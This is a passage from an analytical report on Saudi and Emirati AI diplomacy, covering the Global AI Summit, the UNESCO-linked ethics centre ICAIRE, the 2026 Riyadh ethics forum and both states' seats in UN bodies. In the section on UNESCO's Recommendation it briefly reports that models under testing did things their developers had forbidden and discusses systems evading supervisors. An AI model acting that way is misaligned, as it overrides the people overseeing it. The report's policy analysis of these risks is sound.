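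In December 2025 ICESCO and SDAIA signed their implementation agreement, which provides for joint projects and training in member states. They also published the charter in an academic journal as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). They write in the abstract that Islamic scholars and policymakers have widely endorsed it. Since they are describing their own work, a national law or company policy based on the charter would be more convincing evidence of support.

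### Catastrophic risk at GAIN

GAIN's organisers and partners have publicised almost no results on catastrophic risk. SDAIA's closing release for 2024 mentions no session, agreement or launch about AI-enabled weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over advanced models. The published summaries of the DCO's declaration and the Riyadh Charter contain no clause on these dangers either.

The charter's principles of human control and precaution come nearest. A government could use them to argue for tests of frontier models, but they are general, and the charter is about education, science and culture. SDAIA's deepfake guidelines deal with misuse of AI, though on a much smaller scale.

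The 2024 summit had 150 sessions, and some speakers very likely discussed catastrophic risk, but SDAIA did not include it in the outcomes it advertised. SDAIA described the summit's key output as the need for governments to take "global action" so that AI develops for the good of humanity. This is a need rather than a result, and no government committed to specific steps to address it.

The first two editions deserve some leniency because few governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI before 2023. The third deserves less, since it took place ten months after the Bletchley summit. But SDAIA still had an understandable reason to concentrate on skills and computing power, which governments also put first in their submissions to the UN.

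### The move to September 2027

SDAIA announced in November 2025 that the fourth Global AI Summit would run from 15 to 17 September 2026 at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center in Riyadh. It was still promoting those dates in Barcelona in March. On 6 August 2026, forty days before the summit was due to open, SDAIA moved it to 7 to 9 September 2027.

According to Arab News, the official reason for the delay was a "shared request" from international partners, who wanted more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so quickly. SDAIA added that the delay would let more technology leaders, policymakers and researchers take part. It did not name the partners or say what they wanted to change.

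This is plausible, since a programme planned in 2025 could easily look dated by the following summer, and GAIN depends on organisations such as the ITU and UNESCO to look international. But a year is a long time to consult about a three-day event, and forty days is very short notice for a summit that had 450 speakers last time. If AI is moving that fast, a programme agreed in late 2026 will also be out of date by September 2027.

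Riyadh also hosted a UNESCO forum on AI ethics on almost the same days for which GAIN had originally been scheduled. So the city could still receive foreign delegates in mid-September, and at least one international partner was willing to come. This counts against any explanation that would have ruled out every AI event in Riyadh that month, but it doesn't refute the official explanation. UNESCO's forum had a narrower subject and UNESCO could set its own programme, whereas GAIN also needed company executives, exhibitors and many speakers.

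Riyadh's big investment conference, planned for October, was later also moved to 2027 because of Houthi attacks, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia sets October 2027 date for next iteration of flagship FII* (2026). SDAIA has not given security as a reason for moving GAIN, though the official explanation may well be true but incomplete.

If this is true, it weakens the impression that SDAIA fully controls its own summit, because its partners were able to delay the event by a year. The delay also leaves three years between editions instead of two. But the new date falls in the month when the UN General Assembly opens the session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Riyadh could use GAIN to gather support for a proposal just before diplomats meet in New York, though SDAIA has not announced a plan to do so.

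### GAIN on the four tests

GAIN does not yet pass any of the four tests. SDAIA sets its own agenda, but no other forum has clearly taken up a question because GAIN raised it, and the help for developing countries that GAIN has promoted since 2020 was popular anyway. SDAIA has a share in the Riyadh Charter, which 53 states approved, but there is no sign that it had to overcome opposition from a major power. The charter's index and the agreement on implementation are less than two years old, and ICAIRE is a stronger candidate for a lasting institution. GAIN does bring Riyadh into contact with large technology companies, but in the deals that SDAIA has publicised, the companies offered chips, training and Arabic language models, and none promised to test a frontier model or delay its release.

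## Riyadh's UNESCO-linked ethics centre and the 2026 ethics forum

GAIN is entirely Saudi, so it cannot show that anyone else trusts the kingdom with AI policy. UNESCO's involvement can show some outside trust. UNESCO lets ICAIRE add the UNESCO name to its own, and in September 2026 it held its global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh with SDAIA. How much trust the name shows depends on what a government has to do to get and keep it.

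### The terms of category 2 status

UNESCO's member states approved the basic rules for category 2 institutes and centres in 2013. Under UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016), a government proposes a centre, the Director-General studies whether it is feasible, and the Executive Board makes a recommendation to the General Conference of all member states, which normally decides. The Board considers new proposals only once every two years. A centre that works only within its own country does not qualify.

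The host pays for nearly everything, including UNESCO's evaluations of the centre and the cost of sending a UNESCO official to its board meetings. UNESCO may lend experts or hire the centre for a project, but it does not cover running costs. If the money stops and nobody finds a new source within six months, the Director-General can propose ending the arrangement. UNESCO's *Agreement* with Austria on a human rights centre in Graz gives an idea of the cost, which Saudi Arabia could easily afford many times over. The Austrian government promised €1.51 million in total, other donors were giving €250,000 a year, and the centre had ten researchers, trainers and consultants.

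The centre's board meets at least once a year, appoints the director and approves the budget and work plan. In UNESCO's model agreement, the host government and UNESCO's Director-General each have a representative on the board, and other member states can ask to join. UNESCO's representative is a full member but has no veto. The Director-General "may be consulted" on the choice of director, but the board doesn't have to ask. The centre must be independent of UNESCO, while the host government only has to guarantee it the "functional autonomy" its work requires.

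The 2013 rules capped agreements at six years, but newer agreements run for eight. UNESCO's *Draft Agreement* with India on an ocean training centre has an eight-year term, and the University of Iceland reports that UNESCO renewed its Vigdís language centre for 2026 to 2033. If ICAIRE's agreement also lasts eight years, it will run until about 2032. Before a renewal, evaluators check whether the centre has contributed to UNESCO's programme and kept to its agreed activities. The Director-General then makes a recommendation and the Executive Board decides. The Austrian and Indian texts also let either side leave early with thirty days' notice.

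These reviews put some pressure on a centre, which must also report to UNESCO every two years. But a centre could pass a review by running good courses that fit UNESCO's priorities, even if no government had changed a law on its advice. UNESCO also has little financial reason to close a centre that costs it almost nothing.

In return, the centre may write "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name and use the logo on its letterhead, documents and website. Its director may attend some UNESCO meetings as an observer, at the centre's expense. UNESCO reviews joint publications as it would its own, but takes no legal responsibility for the centre's actions. These rules do not authorise the centre to set standards on UNESCO's behalf or speak for its member states.

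When UNESCO's members approved ICAIRE, they let a Saudi-funded centre join a group that, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*, already has more than 100 members. Press coverage has overstated this status, with Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* saying that the members selected Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda". Asharq Al-Awsat also calls ICAIRE the first category 2 centre dedicated to AI ethics. This is true only of ethics specifically, since the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Slovenia was already working on AI under UNESCO's auspices.

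### Four years from proposal to statute

Saudi Arabia proposed the centre to UNESCO in March 2022 with support from Kuwait and Oman, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils International Center for AI Research and Ethics*. The Saudi cabinet approved it on 25 July 2023, according to AAP's *Announcement of ICAIRE's Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center*. The government was still negotiating with UNESCO at the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO*.

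Prince Badr bin Farhan, the Saudi culture minister, presented the centre at UNESCO's General Conference in Paris that November, and within a week the member states had given it category 2 status. Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, led the Saudi side on the occasion, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). The decision allowed UNESCO to sign an agreement. The Saudi government, UNESCO and ICAIRE signed it ten months later, on the first day of GAIN in September 2024, so the kingdom could announce an agreement with a UN agency at its own summit.

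In August 2026 the cabinet approved ICAIRE's statute, and the official gazette published it. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center* summarises the statute's 23 articles. ICAIRE has legal personality as well as financial and administrative independence, and its activities cover all UNESCO member states. Its four tasks are supporting AI research and development, raising awareness of ethics, making recommendations and building skills. To carry them out, it can open branches abroad, advise on technical matters, publish reports, sign agreements with foreign bodies, charge fees and accept donations.

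ICAIRE had by then been operating for about three years. The cabinet's 2023 decision already covered the centre's legal personality and independence, so the delay does not necessarily mean that Saudi Arabia had neglected a duty. The statute gave the centre a fuller legal basis a few weeks before foreign delegates arrived for the ethics forum.

### How far ICAIRE is independent of SDAIA

Alghamdi represented the Saudi government at the 2024 signing as SDAIA's president. He also chaired ICAIRE's board, according to Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*, so he represented one party to the agreement and chaired another. Summaries of the 2026 statute do not name the board's members, so someone else may have become chairman since the signing.

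Other evidence suggests that the centre has close ties to the Saudi government. OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry in its policy database, lists SDAIA as the organisation responsible for the centre. A national contact point submitted the entry, so this is probably how Saudi officials classify ICAIRE. The centre's acting head is Majid Alshehry, and Leaders MENA names SDAIA's spokesman as Majid Al-Shehri. They may well be the same person, although the similar names don't prove it. According to Arab News, ICAIRE attended the September forum to represent the kingdom, whereas one would expect a centre that serves every UNESCO member to represent itself.

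None of this breaks UNESCO's rules. Governments often have a strong say in the centres they pay for. The board of the centre in Graz, for example, has seats for Austria, its region of Styria and the city. The connection may even make ICAIRE more useful, because its recommendations on Saudi AI rules can easily reach someone with the power to adopt them.

The connection matters most where ICAIRE's findings would be unwelcome. If its researchers concluded that one of SDAIA's own systems violated people's privacy, or that Humain should delay a model because nobody had tested it properly, they would have to publish this under a board whose chairman, at least in 2024, ran SDAIA. Both SDAIA and Humain answer to the crown prince. Such a report would be much better evidence of independence than any clause in the statute. ICAIRE has publicised studies and workshops so far, but no report like this.

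### What the Recommendation asks for

ICAIRE's main subject is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Work on the Recommendation began in 2018. According to Inter Press Service, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said when she presented the finished text that many people had thought it extremely hard, if not impossible, for 193 states to find common ground.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values, including human dignity and a healthy environment, and ten principles, such as fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and human oversight. Most of the text covers eleven policy areas, among them education, health, gender and work. It calls on governments to assess how AI systems may affect people's rights, investigate harm and give victims redress. It also says they should not grant AI systems legal personality, since a company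 could then blame its software. The Recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance. These demands are much firmer than anything in the DCO's declaration, and some governments would find them hard to follow.

The Recommendation covers frontier models because it defines AI broadly, by what it can do rather than by the techniques of 2021. Some of its clauses would also help against catastrophic risk. Under these clauses, developers should prevent unwanted harm throughout a system's life and, before release to the market, test any system that could endanger human rights. A diplomat who wants governments to test frontier models before release could therefore start from a text that UNESCO's members have already accepted.

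The Recommendation lacks the detail the diplomat would need, however, if a developer discovered that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It sets no danger level at which the developer should stop, no standard for sufficient testing and no procedure for warning other governments. It reads as a guide for ministries that buy and regulate ordinary AI systems, which is understandable for a text from 2021.

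The Recommendation is even less suited to loss of control. It says that people may leave some decisions to AI, but that humans always remain responsible and AI should not as a rule make decisions about life and death. This helps settle whom to blame when a system does damage, but it offers little help if the system evades its supervisors, because the Recommendation assumes that somebody can step in. That assumption looks weaker now. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have since July 2026 reported cases in which models under testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

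UNESCO's membership is a further difficulty. China is a member, but the United States was not one in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. After that, even a much stricter Recommendation would lack the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

### What ICAIRE has produced

ICAIRE's largest programme is Elevate, which offers AI courses to women, especially in developing countries. A website in ICAIRE's name lists a target of 25,000 women in more than 100 countries by 2027, with Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners. This is very probably the promise that SDAIA and Google Cloud made at GAIN in 2022, since taken over by ICAIRE. The website does not list the number of women who have completed a course, which would be more useful than the target and should be available by 2027.

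The first International AI Olympiad, held in Riyadh in 2024 with UNESCO and IRCAI as partners, was much smaller, with 90 contestants from 25 countries, 44 of whom won awards. ICAIRE has also worked on a glossary of data and AI terms in three languages. Ministries that write rules in Arabic need agreed terms for new technical ideas, and using the same terms in several countries would make it easier for officials to compare their rules. Middle East AI News reports that ICAIRE also supports North African countries that are developing Arabic-language AI.

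ICAIRE has less research to show. Its newsroom lists a joint project on AI ethics principles and practice, and a study of data centres and energy in Saudi Arabia written with KAPSARC, a Riyadh energy think tank. It also reports a virtual workshop for more than 350 media professionals on AI ethics and on hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. Of the twelve stories listed, four describe visits by diplomats or journalists, and two are about television interviews with Abdulrahman Habib, then the centre's president. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that receiving guests and explaining the kingdom's role take up a fair share of the centre's work.

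None of these results is a policy text that another state has adopted. Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent is the Riyadh Charter, but ICAIRE did not sign the agreement to put it into practice. ICESCO reported that its director-general and Alghamdi signed the agreement at SDAIA's headquarters. ICAIRE would have been an obvious partner because its official tasks include advising on AI ethics policy, but SDAIA apparently preferred to handle the most important Saudi text on AI ethics itself.

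### The forum of September 2026

The fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, the first in an Arab country, took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, after editions in Prague, Kranj and Bangkok. SDAIA and UNESCO co-hosted it in collaboration with ICAIRE, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*. Prince Badr said in Ajel News' *Saudi culture minister announces UNESCO AI ethics forum in Riyadh* that hosting it reflected the kingdom's "prominent international role". The forum also filled a gap for Saudi Arabia left by GAIN, which SDAIA had just moved to 2027.

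Ministers met in a closed session, while other participants attended panels and workshops. ICAIRE, UNESCO and IRCAI organised a research workshop. In a call for papers published by IRCAI, they asked scholars to assess how far countries had implemented the Recommendation. Five years on, researchers who answer honestly will have to describe governments that have done very little.

Two days before UNESCO's forum opened, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI. Åsa Regner, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told the press that delegates would discuss this, along with cooperation between companies and governments, according to Arab News. The forum can evidently take up frontier AI at short notice. But the speakers Arab News quotes from the opening all worked for UNESCO, SDAIA or ICAIRE, so it is unclear whether anybody who could slow a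 training run was taking part.

Alghamdi described the forum as a showcase for the best initiatives and experiences in the field, and Regner spoke of exchanges between nations, scientists and technology experts. Neither is quoted as promising a declaration. Ministers may speak more freely behind closed doors, but outsiders cannot tell whether they negotiated anything or only read out statements.

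### Counting heads in Riyadh

Reports on the forum give 1,200 participants, 16,000 registrations and 10,000 visitors. These figures could all be correct, because they probably measure different things, and they look like evidence that Saudi Arabia can draw a large audience.

The 16,000 registrations may include people who watched online or stayed at home. Organisers of large events sometimes count visitors by adding up the daily totals, so someone who comes on all four days is counted four times. If every visitor in Riyadh had attended all four days and been counted this way, 10,000 visits would mean 2,500 people. A government that wanted to impress investors would quote the 16,000, but the 1,200 participants are the better starting point for anyone interested in governance, because they are most likely the delegates, speakers and invited guests.

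Even that figure is a poor measure of influence, because it counts every participant equally. One minister with instructions from Washington or Beijing would matter more than several hundred consultants. A list of names and offices would be far more useful, like the short one Britain published on safety testing at Bletchley.

Reports also disagree on the number of sessions. Some give 30 and others 100, perhaps because the lower figure covers only the main programme and the higher one includes workshops and side events. If so, the higher figure counts a workshop and the ministers' meeting equally. Neither total shows how many sessions dealt with frontier models.

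Regner's own figures are more solid. She said UNESCO has worked with 78 countries on AI strategies and policies, and 58 have completed its readiness assessment, which examines how well a country's laws, economy, schools and technology are prepared for AI. The assessment requires some work from a government, and a sceptic can check the results country by country. But a government can complete it without passing a law. The figures also cover UNESCO's work worldwide, so Riyadh cannot credit them to the forum or ICAIRE.

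### A useful niche or a comfortable one

Saudi Arabia has some good reasons to specialise in ethics. It would struggle to compete with Britain's AI Security Institute in testing frontier models, but few institutions train officials from poorer countries or work on AI policy in Arabic. Those countries already have problems such as biased software in public services, and their ministries may have only a handful of people who understand AI. If ICAIRE trains the people who later regulate AI in thirty countries, Riyadh will have contacts there for decades, and some of those officials may eventually deal with frontier models too.

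A critic would answer that ethics appeals to hosts because it rarely forces anyone to choose. Almost every government can support fairness and education, but governments would disagree sharply about who may inspect an unreleased model or whether a company should halt a training run. A host that took up those questions would risk offending the United States, on which it depends for chips, and might have to accept limits on its own AI companies. The Recommendation's bans on mass surveillance and social scoring would also be awkward for a centre so close to the authority that holds the state's data. ICAIRE can spend years on courses and glossaries without addressing any of these issues.

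ICAIRE's legal powers partly support the critic. The statute allows it to carry out research, publish technical reports, advise others and sign agreements with foreign institutions. It could therefore ask the British institute to train its staff, or it could test openly released models, such as those from Chinese developers, for dangerous abilities in Arabic, where safety measures may work less well than in English. Such tests would fit the Recommendation's principle of safety and help institutes that have few Arabic speakers. ICAIRE already has the mandate for this work. It would need money, which Saudi Arabia has plenty of, and a handful of good engineers.

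It is too early to say that ICAIRE is deliberately avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. Its statute is only months old, and a young centre with a mandate from an ethics organisation will naturally begin with training. But its chosen niche gives Riyadh influence mainly over how other countries learn to use AI. Riyadh would gain a say over catastrophic risk only if ICAIRE produced something that frontier developers or safety institutes needed.

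### The centre and the forum on the four tests

On agenda control, the Riyadh forum took up Amodei's call, but the idea came from a developer and Regner announced it. If the subject is also on the next host's programme, UNESCO will deserve more of the credit than Saudi Arabia. On drafting control, there is no sign that either the forum or ICAIRE produced a negotiated text that could contain Saudi wording.

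ICAIRE does better as a lasting institution. It has staff, a statute and a two-year-old agreement with UNESCO, and people from other countries have taken its courses and entered its Olympiad. It would fully pass the test if foreign governments or researchers relied on its studies and advice. As for access, Google Cloud and Microsoft help it teach women about AI, but neither company has publicly changed how it tests or releases a model because of anything ICAIRE said.

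## Abu Dhabi's diplomacy at the United Nations, and both states' seats in standing bodies

While Saudi Arabia was building up its own summit and ethics centre, the Emirates held one of the ten two-year seats on the UN Security Council, from January 2022 to December 2023. ChatGPT came out about halfway through that term, so the Emirates were on the Council when it first had to decide whether AI fell within its remit.

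The Emirates had shown an interest earlier, in 2018, when they and Switzerland asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to set up a group on how governments should deal with new technology. Guterres then created the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, gave this account in a July 2023 debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Sharaf had an obvious motive to play up his country's part, and others may also have contributed to the idea. The panel's executive director, Amandeep Singh Gill, later became Guterres's envoy on technology.

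### The Security Council term

The Security Council's presidency changes every month, and the president can call a debate on a subject of its choice. The Emirates held the presidency in June 2023 and Britain held it in July. In June the two countries co-wrote Resolution 2686, on how hate speech, racism and extremism can feed conflict. In July Britain held the Council's first debate on AI. The Emirates could have held that debate a month earlier but chose other subjects for their presidency, including tolerance.

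Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, was one of the guests in July. He said that nobody had standards for testing frontier systems, which left companies knowing more than governments. At the debate, Sharaf said he wanted governments to agree on common rules for AI while companies and states were still willing to talk. He also wanted AI to help peacemakers, for instance by detecting terrorist activity. He warned that biased systems could undo decades of progress against discrimination, and he asked for rules flexible enough not to hold back research in emerging countries.

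Other members went further on catastrophic risk. Mozambique, which has no AI industry to protect, wanted a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatens human existence. China said people must be able to pause AI at critical moments, and Brazil worried about AI systems that design new pathogens. Sharaf mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure but not biological weapons or loss of control, and he did not address Clark's call for testing. However, each speaker had only a few minutes, and no government promised anything.

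Brazil and Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee it. Since Russia has a veto, the Council could hardly have adopted rules for AI even if the Emirates had drafted some.

Five months later, on 19 December 2023, the Emirates and Albania convened an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session that any Council member can call and that ends without a decision. It covered AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, and any UN member could attend. According to a preview by the independent organisation Security Council Report, *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), the hosts invited the UN's head of communications, a digital anthropologist and the co-founder of a start-up that uses AI against online harm, but nobody from a frontier developer.

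The hosts asked which tools the Council should use to assess how disruptive AI could be, a question that could have led to discussion of frontier AI. Their other questions dealt with women and young people, intolerant ideology and the public communication of peacekeeping missions. Security Council Report expected members to disagree about whether the world needs a new AI agency, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres had supported such an agency in July.

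In his opening remarks, Sharaf did not take a side on the agency. He said the UAE had two priorities for any international framework, that countries have room to develop AI in their own national or regional way and that the states that moved first not leave poorer ones further behind. He also wanted governments to manage how and what AI learns, not only its consequences. Al Olama, by contrast, argued in Geneva in 2026 for governing outcomes.

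The Emirates and Albania both left the Council twelve days after the meeting, so neither could follow it up there. The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) still referred to the meeting a year and a half later, in a statement on hate speech.

The effort looks like an extension of the Emirates' existing concern with intolerance. They had written a resolution on the subject, and AI was a new way to spread intolerance. That is a reasonable topic for a body that deals with wars, but it gave the Emirates little practice in negotiating over the dangers of frontier models.

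### Who wrote the General Assembly's texts

After 2023 the main UN negotiations on AI took place in the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China led one on capacity-building that July. Each had well over a hundred co-sponsors, and the Emirates were at most one of them. Co-sponsorship is poor evidence of influence, because a government could add its name without helping to draft the text.

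The General Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run the talks that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that consultations began on 17 January 2025 and the first full draft came out on 19 March. Governments held five readings of that draft alone. Four revised versions followed, the last on 17 July, and the Assembly adopted the resolution at the end of August. Costa Rica and Spain controlled the drafting throughout those seven months.

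The calendar contains no national positions, so Sharaf's 2023 remarks are the best guide to what the Emirates wanted. The final resolution fits his priorities well. The UN General Assembly included capacity gaps among the Dialogue's subjects, along with the "interoperability and compatibility" of approaches to governing AI. The latter subject leaves countries free to take different approaches.

But many other countries wanted this too. The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, has consistently asked for developing countries to have a fair part in governing AI, and both Gulf states belong to it. A text that satisfies more than a hundred governments will usually satisfy the Emirates as well. Crediting the Emirates with a particular sentence would require a draft without it, a later Emirati proposal to add it, and a subsequent draft that includes it.

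The United States, by contrast, forced a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members anyway, by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates therefore either voted in favour or were among the 72 members that did not vote, and with a majority that large, neither choice carried much risk.

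The American objection lowers the value of anything a Gulf state might achieve in the Panel or the Dialogue, even a central role, because the country with the most important AI developers does not accept that the UN should be holding talks on AI.

### How the Dialogue gets its chairs

The Emirates had no special role when the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and Al Olama attended as a member of one of 163 national delegations. He also met Guterres on the sidelines and reaffirmed Emirati support for the UN's work on AI, according to the official account on Zawya.

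The president of the General Assembly, whom the member states elect for one year, appoints both co-chairs of the Dialogue, and a country cannot offer to host and chair it as it can a summit in the AI summit series. The president announced the first pair in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025), eight months before the Geneva meeting. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next president chose the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea on 16 October 2026 to co-chair the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

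All four co-chairs so far are their countries' permanent representatives in New York. If that continues, the Emirati candidate would be Mohamed Abushahab, the ambassador there, rather than the AI minister. His chances would depend on the Assembly's president and on his own reputation among other diplomats. Money probably matters much less here than in hosting a summit, since one co-chair comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 inhabitants.

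Missing the 2027 post matters more than missing the first, because only the 2027 co-chairs have to broker common understandings among governments. The next opening is in 2028, if the Assembly decides to continue the Dialogue, and by then the Emirates will also have their own summit to run.

### Money promised and money spent

Because governments care so much about capacity-building, funding for poorer countries is an obvious way for the Emirates to gain goodwill at the UN. Emirati diplomats regularly promise support in general terms. In 2023, Sharaf asked for ways to share technical knowledge with developing countries, and in the official account of Al Olama's visit to Geneva, the Emirates commit to cooperation without naming a sum.

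At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure and services in African countries.

The $1 billion is a pledge. Before it can help a clinic in Kenya use an AI system, the donor has to choose projects, sign contracts and transfer the money, and it can stop or slow down at each step. The headline figure also counts grants and loans the same way. A grant to train officials costs the donor the full amount, while a loan for a data centre is repaid with interest, and the contract to build it may go to a company from the donor's own country. Until there is a list of projects and the payments made to each, the figure shows only what the Emirates want African governments to expect, and none of it should count as spent.

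A payment to the UN process itself would be easier to check, since donors are supposed to declare these publicly. Paying for a hundred delegates to fly to New York in May 2027, for example, would cost the Emirates very little by their standards. It would not give the Emirates a say over the agenda, but the delegates would remember who had paid.

### Experts with a flag

Both states have also placed people on expert bodies. Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for a year, with 39 members from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists one member from each of the two states. The Emirati member was Al Olama, the serving minister, and the Saudi member was Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist at King Saud University who also sits on the Shura Council, an appointed assembly that advises the king.

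All the members served "in their personal capacity", according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In principle, they spoke as experts and took no instructions. But it is hard to see how Al Olama, as a minister, could have signed a recommendation that his own cabinet opposed. Serving officials from Spain, Singapore and South Korea were also members.

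The Saudi press treated the seat as the kingdom's. Saudi Gazette reported that the UN had chosen Al-Abdulkarim "to represent the Kingdom". A delegation from SDAIA took part in the body's first in-person meeting, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting* (2023).

Al-Abdulkarim may have had more influence earlier, as a member of the expert group that helped prepare UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. She also contributed to the G20's AI policy. Experts at that stage draft text that ministers later argue over, and much of it survives, though outsiders can't tell which parts were hers.

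The Advisory Body proposed an international scientific panel on AI, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* recounts, and the Assembly created one in 2025. The panel is the most important lasting result that either Gulf state has helped produce at the UN, although two of the Advisory Body's 39 members can claim only a small part of the credit.

Membership also put them both in contact with people from companies that build frontier models. James Manyika of Google was a co-chair, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. So was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a research centre in Cambridge on existential risk. A year of drafting together is more useful contact than a brief meeting at a summit. But Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, a month before the body's mandate ended, and a contact like hers is much less useful once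 the person has changed jobs.

The Emirates, unlike Saudi Arabia, have a national on the new Scientific Panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Tuka Alhanai of New York University Abu Dhabi, who studies how to make machine-learning systems robust when they help people make sensitive decisions. Her 39 colleagues include researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. Alhanai can argue for including a subject in the Panel's annual report and volunteer for a working group, but she cannot commit the Emirates to anything.

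Her government welcomed the appointment. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) called her "one of two representatives from the Arab region", although under the UN's rules she does not represent anyone. Panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests and keep the disclosures up to date. This matters in her case because Abu Dhabi's government funds her university's campus, though the funding is not evidence that she takes orders from the government.

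Other governments share this concern. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because the expert Russia nominated works for a leading state-owned bank.

The lack of a Saudi member is probably not a snub. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, so about one in 65 succeeded. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. SDAIA had been signing agreements with the first two for years, but evidently those ties did not secure a Saudi seat, which is to the UN's credit.

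The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel whose members are nominated by governments and don't claim to be independent of them. For the first full edition, in January 2025, the Saudi adviser came from SDAIA and the Emirati one from the prime minister's office. Advisers comment on drafts, while Bengio and his team of writers decide what goes in. Of all these expert posts, this one is the closest to catastrophic risk, since the report is almost entirely about what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. An adviser who read the drafts carefully could at least explain the dangers to ministers at home.

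### Clubs outside the UN

Saudi Arabia has done better than the Emirates outside the UN. Alghamdi announced the kingdom's entry into the Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi in February 2026 (Gad, 2026, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab country to join GPAI*, citing SDAIA's statement). The partnership had 46 member countries, and Saudi Arabia was the first Arab state to join, so the Emirates were not yet members. The Emirates also had no member's seat in the OECD's own work on AI.

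Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* reports that Alghamdi also cited the kingdom's rank of third in the world for contributions to the OECD's AI policy database, with more than 60 policies. A national contact point submits these entries, so the ranking mainly reflects how diligently officials submit them. A country with three strict laws would rank far below one with sixty strategies and training schemes.

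His plan to extend the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor to the Middle East is more interesting. The monitor collects reports of harm that AI has caused. Regulators need this sort of record, and people who search in English could easily miss incidents reported in Arabic. The plan would work only if local newspapers were willing to report failures of state-owned systems.

Riyadh has had someone connected to this work. The OECD's expert profile *Abdulrahman Habib* lists the ICAIRE director as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents, but the centre has since had an acting head, so the profile may be out of date. Habib was previously deputy research director at SDAIA, where he led development of the Saudi AI ethics principles. He says he is honoured to represent the Saudi delegation on AI ethics, but the profile carries a disclaimer that opinions on the site are the authors' own. He seems to have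 been both a national delegate and an independent expert at once, much like Al Olama.

The Digital Cooperation Organization gives Saudi Arabia a permanent secretariat close at hand, which a seat in a standing body cannot. Its headquarters are in Riyadh, and its first secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, is Saudi. Its staff prepare the papers, remember what each member said last year and know which compromise failed. Tallberg counts such a secretariat among a chair's main advantages. The drawback for Saudi Arabia is that the organisation has no frontier developers among its members.

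Saudi Arabia also belongs to the G20, the group of the largest economies, while the Emirates attend only when the host invites them. The kingdom held the presidency for only a year, in 2020, but its permanent membership gives the crown prince a place alongside the American and Chinese leaders at an annual summit that he does not have to organise. They do not always all attend. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and neither Xi Jinping nor the crown prince went. This may still be the most valuable seat either state has for frontier AI, if a Saudi leader used it for that purpose in a year when the American and Chinese leaders came.

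China proposed another forum in 2025, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It is not clear whether either Gulf state has joined. Membership would give them a seat alongside China, one of the two powers that build frontier models, but might annoy the other, the United States, which supplies their chips.

| Body | Saudi Arabia | Emirates | What the place allows |
|---|---|---|---|
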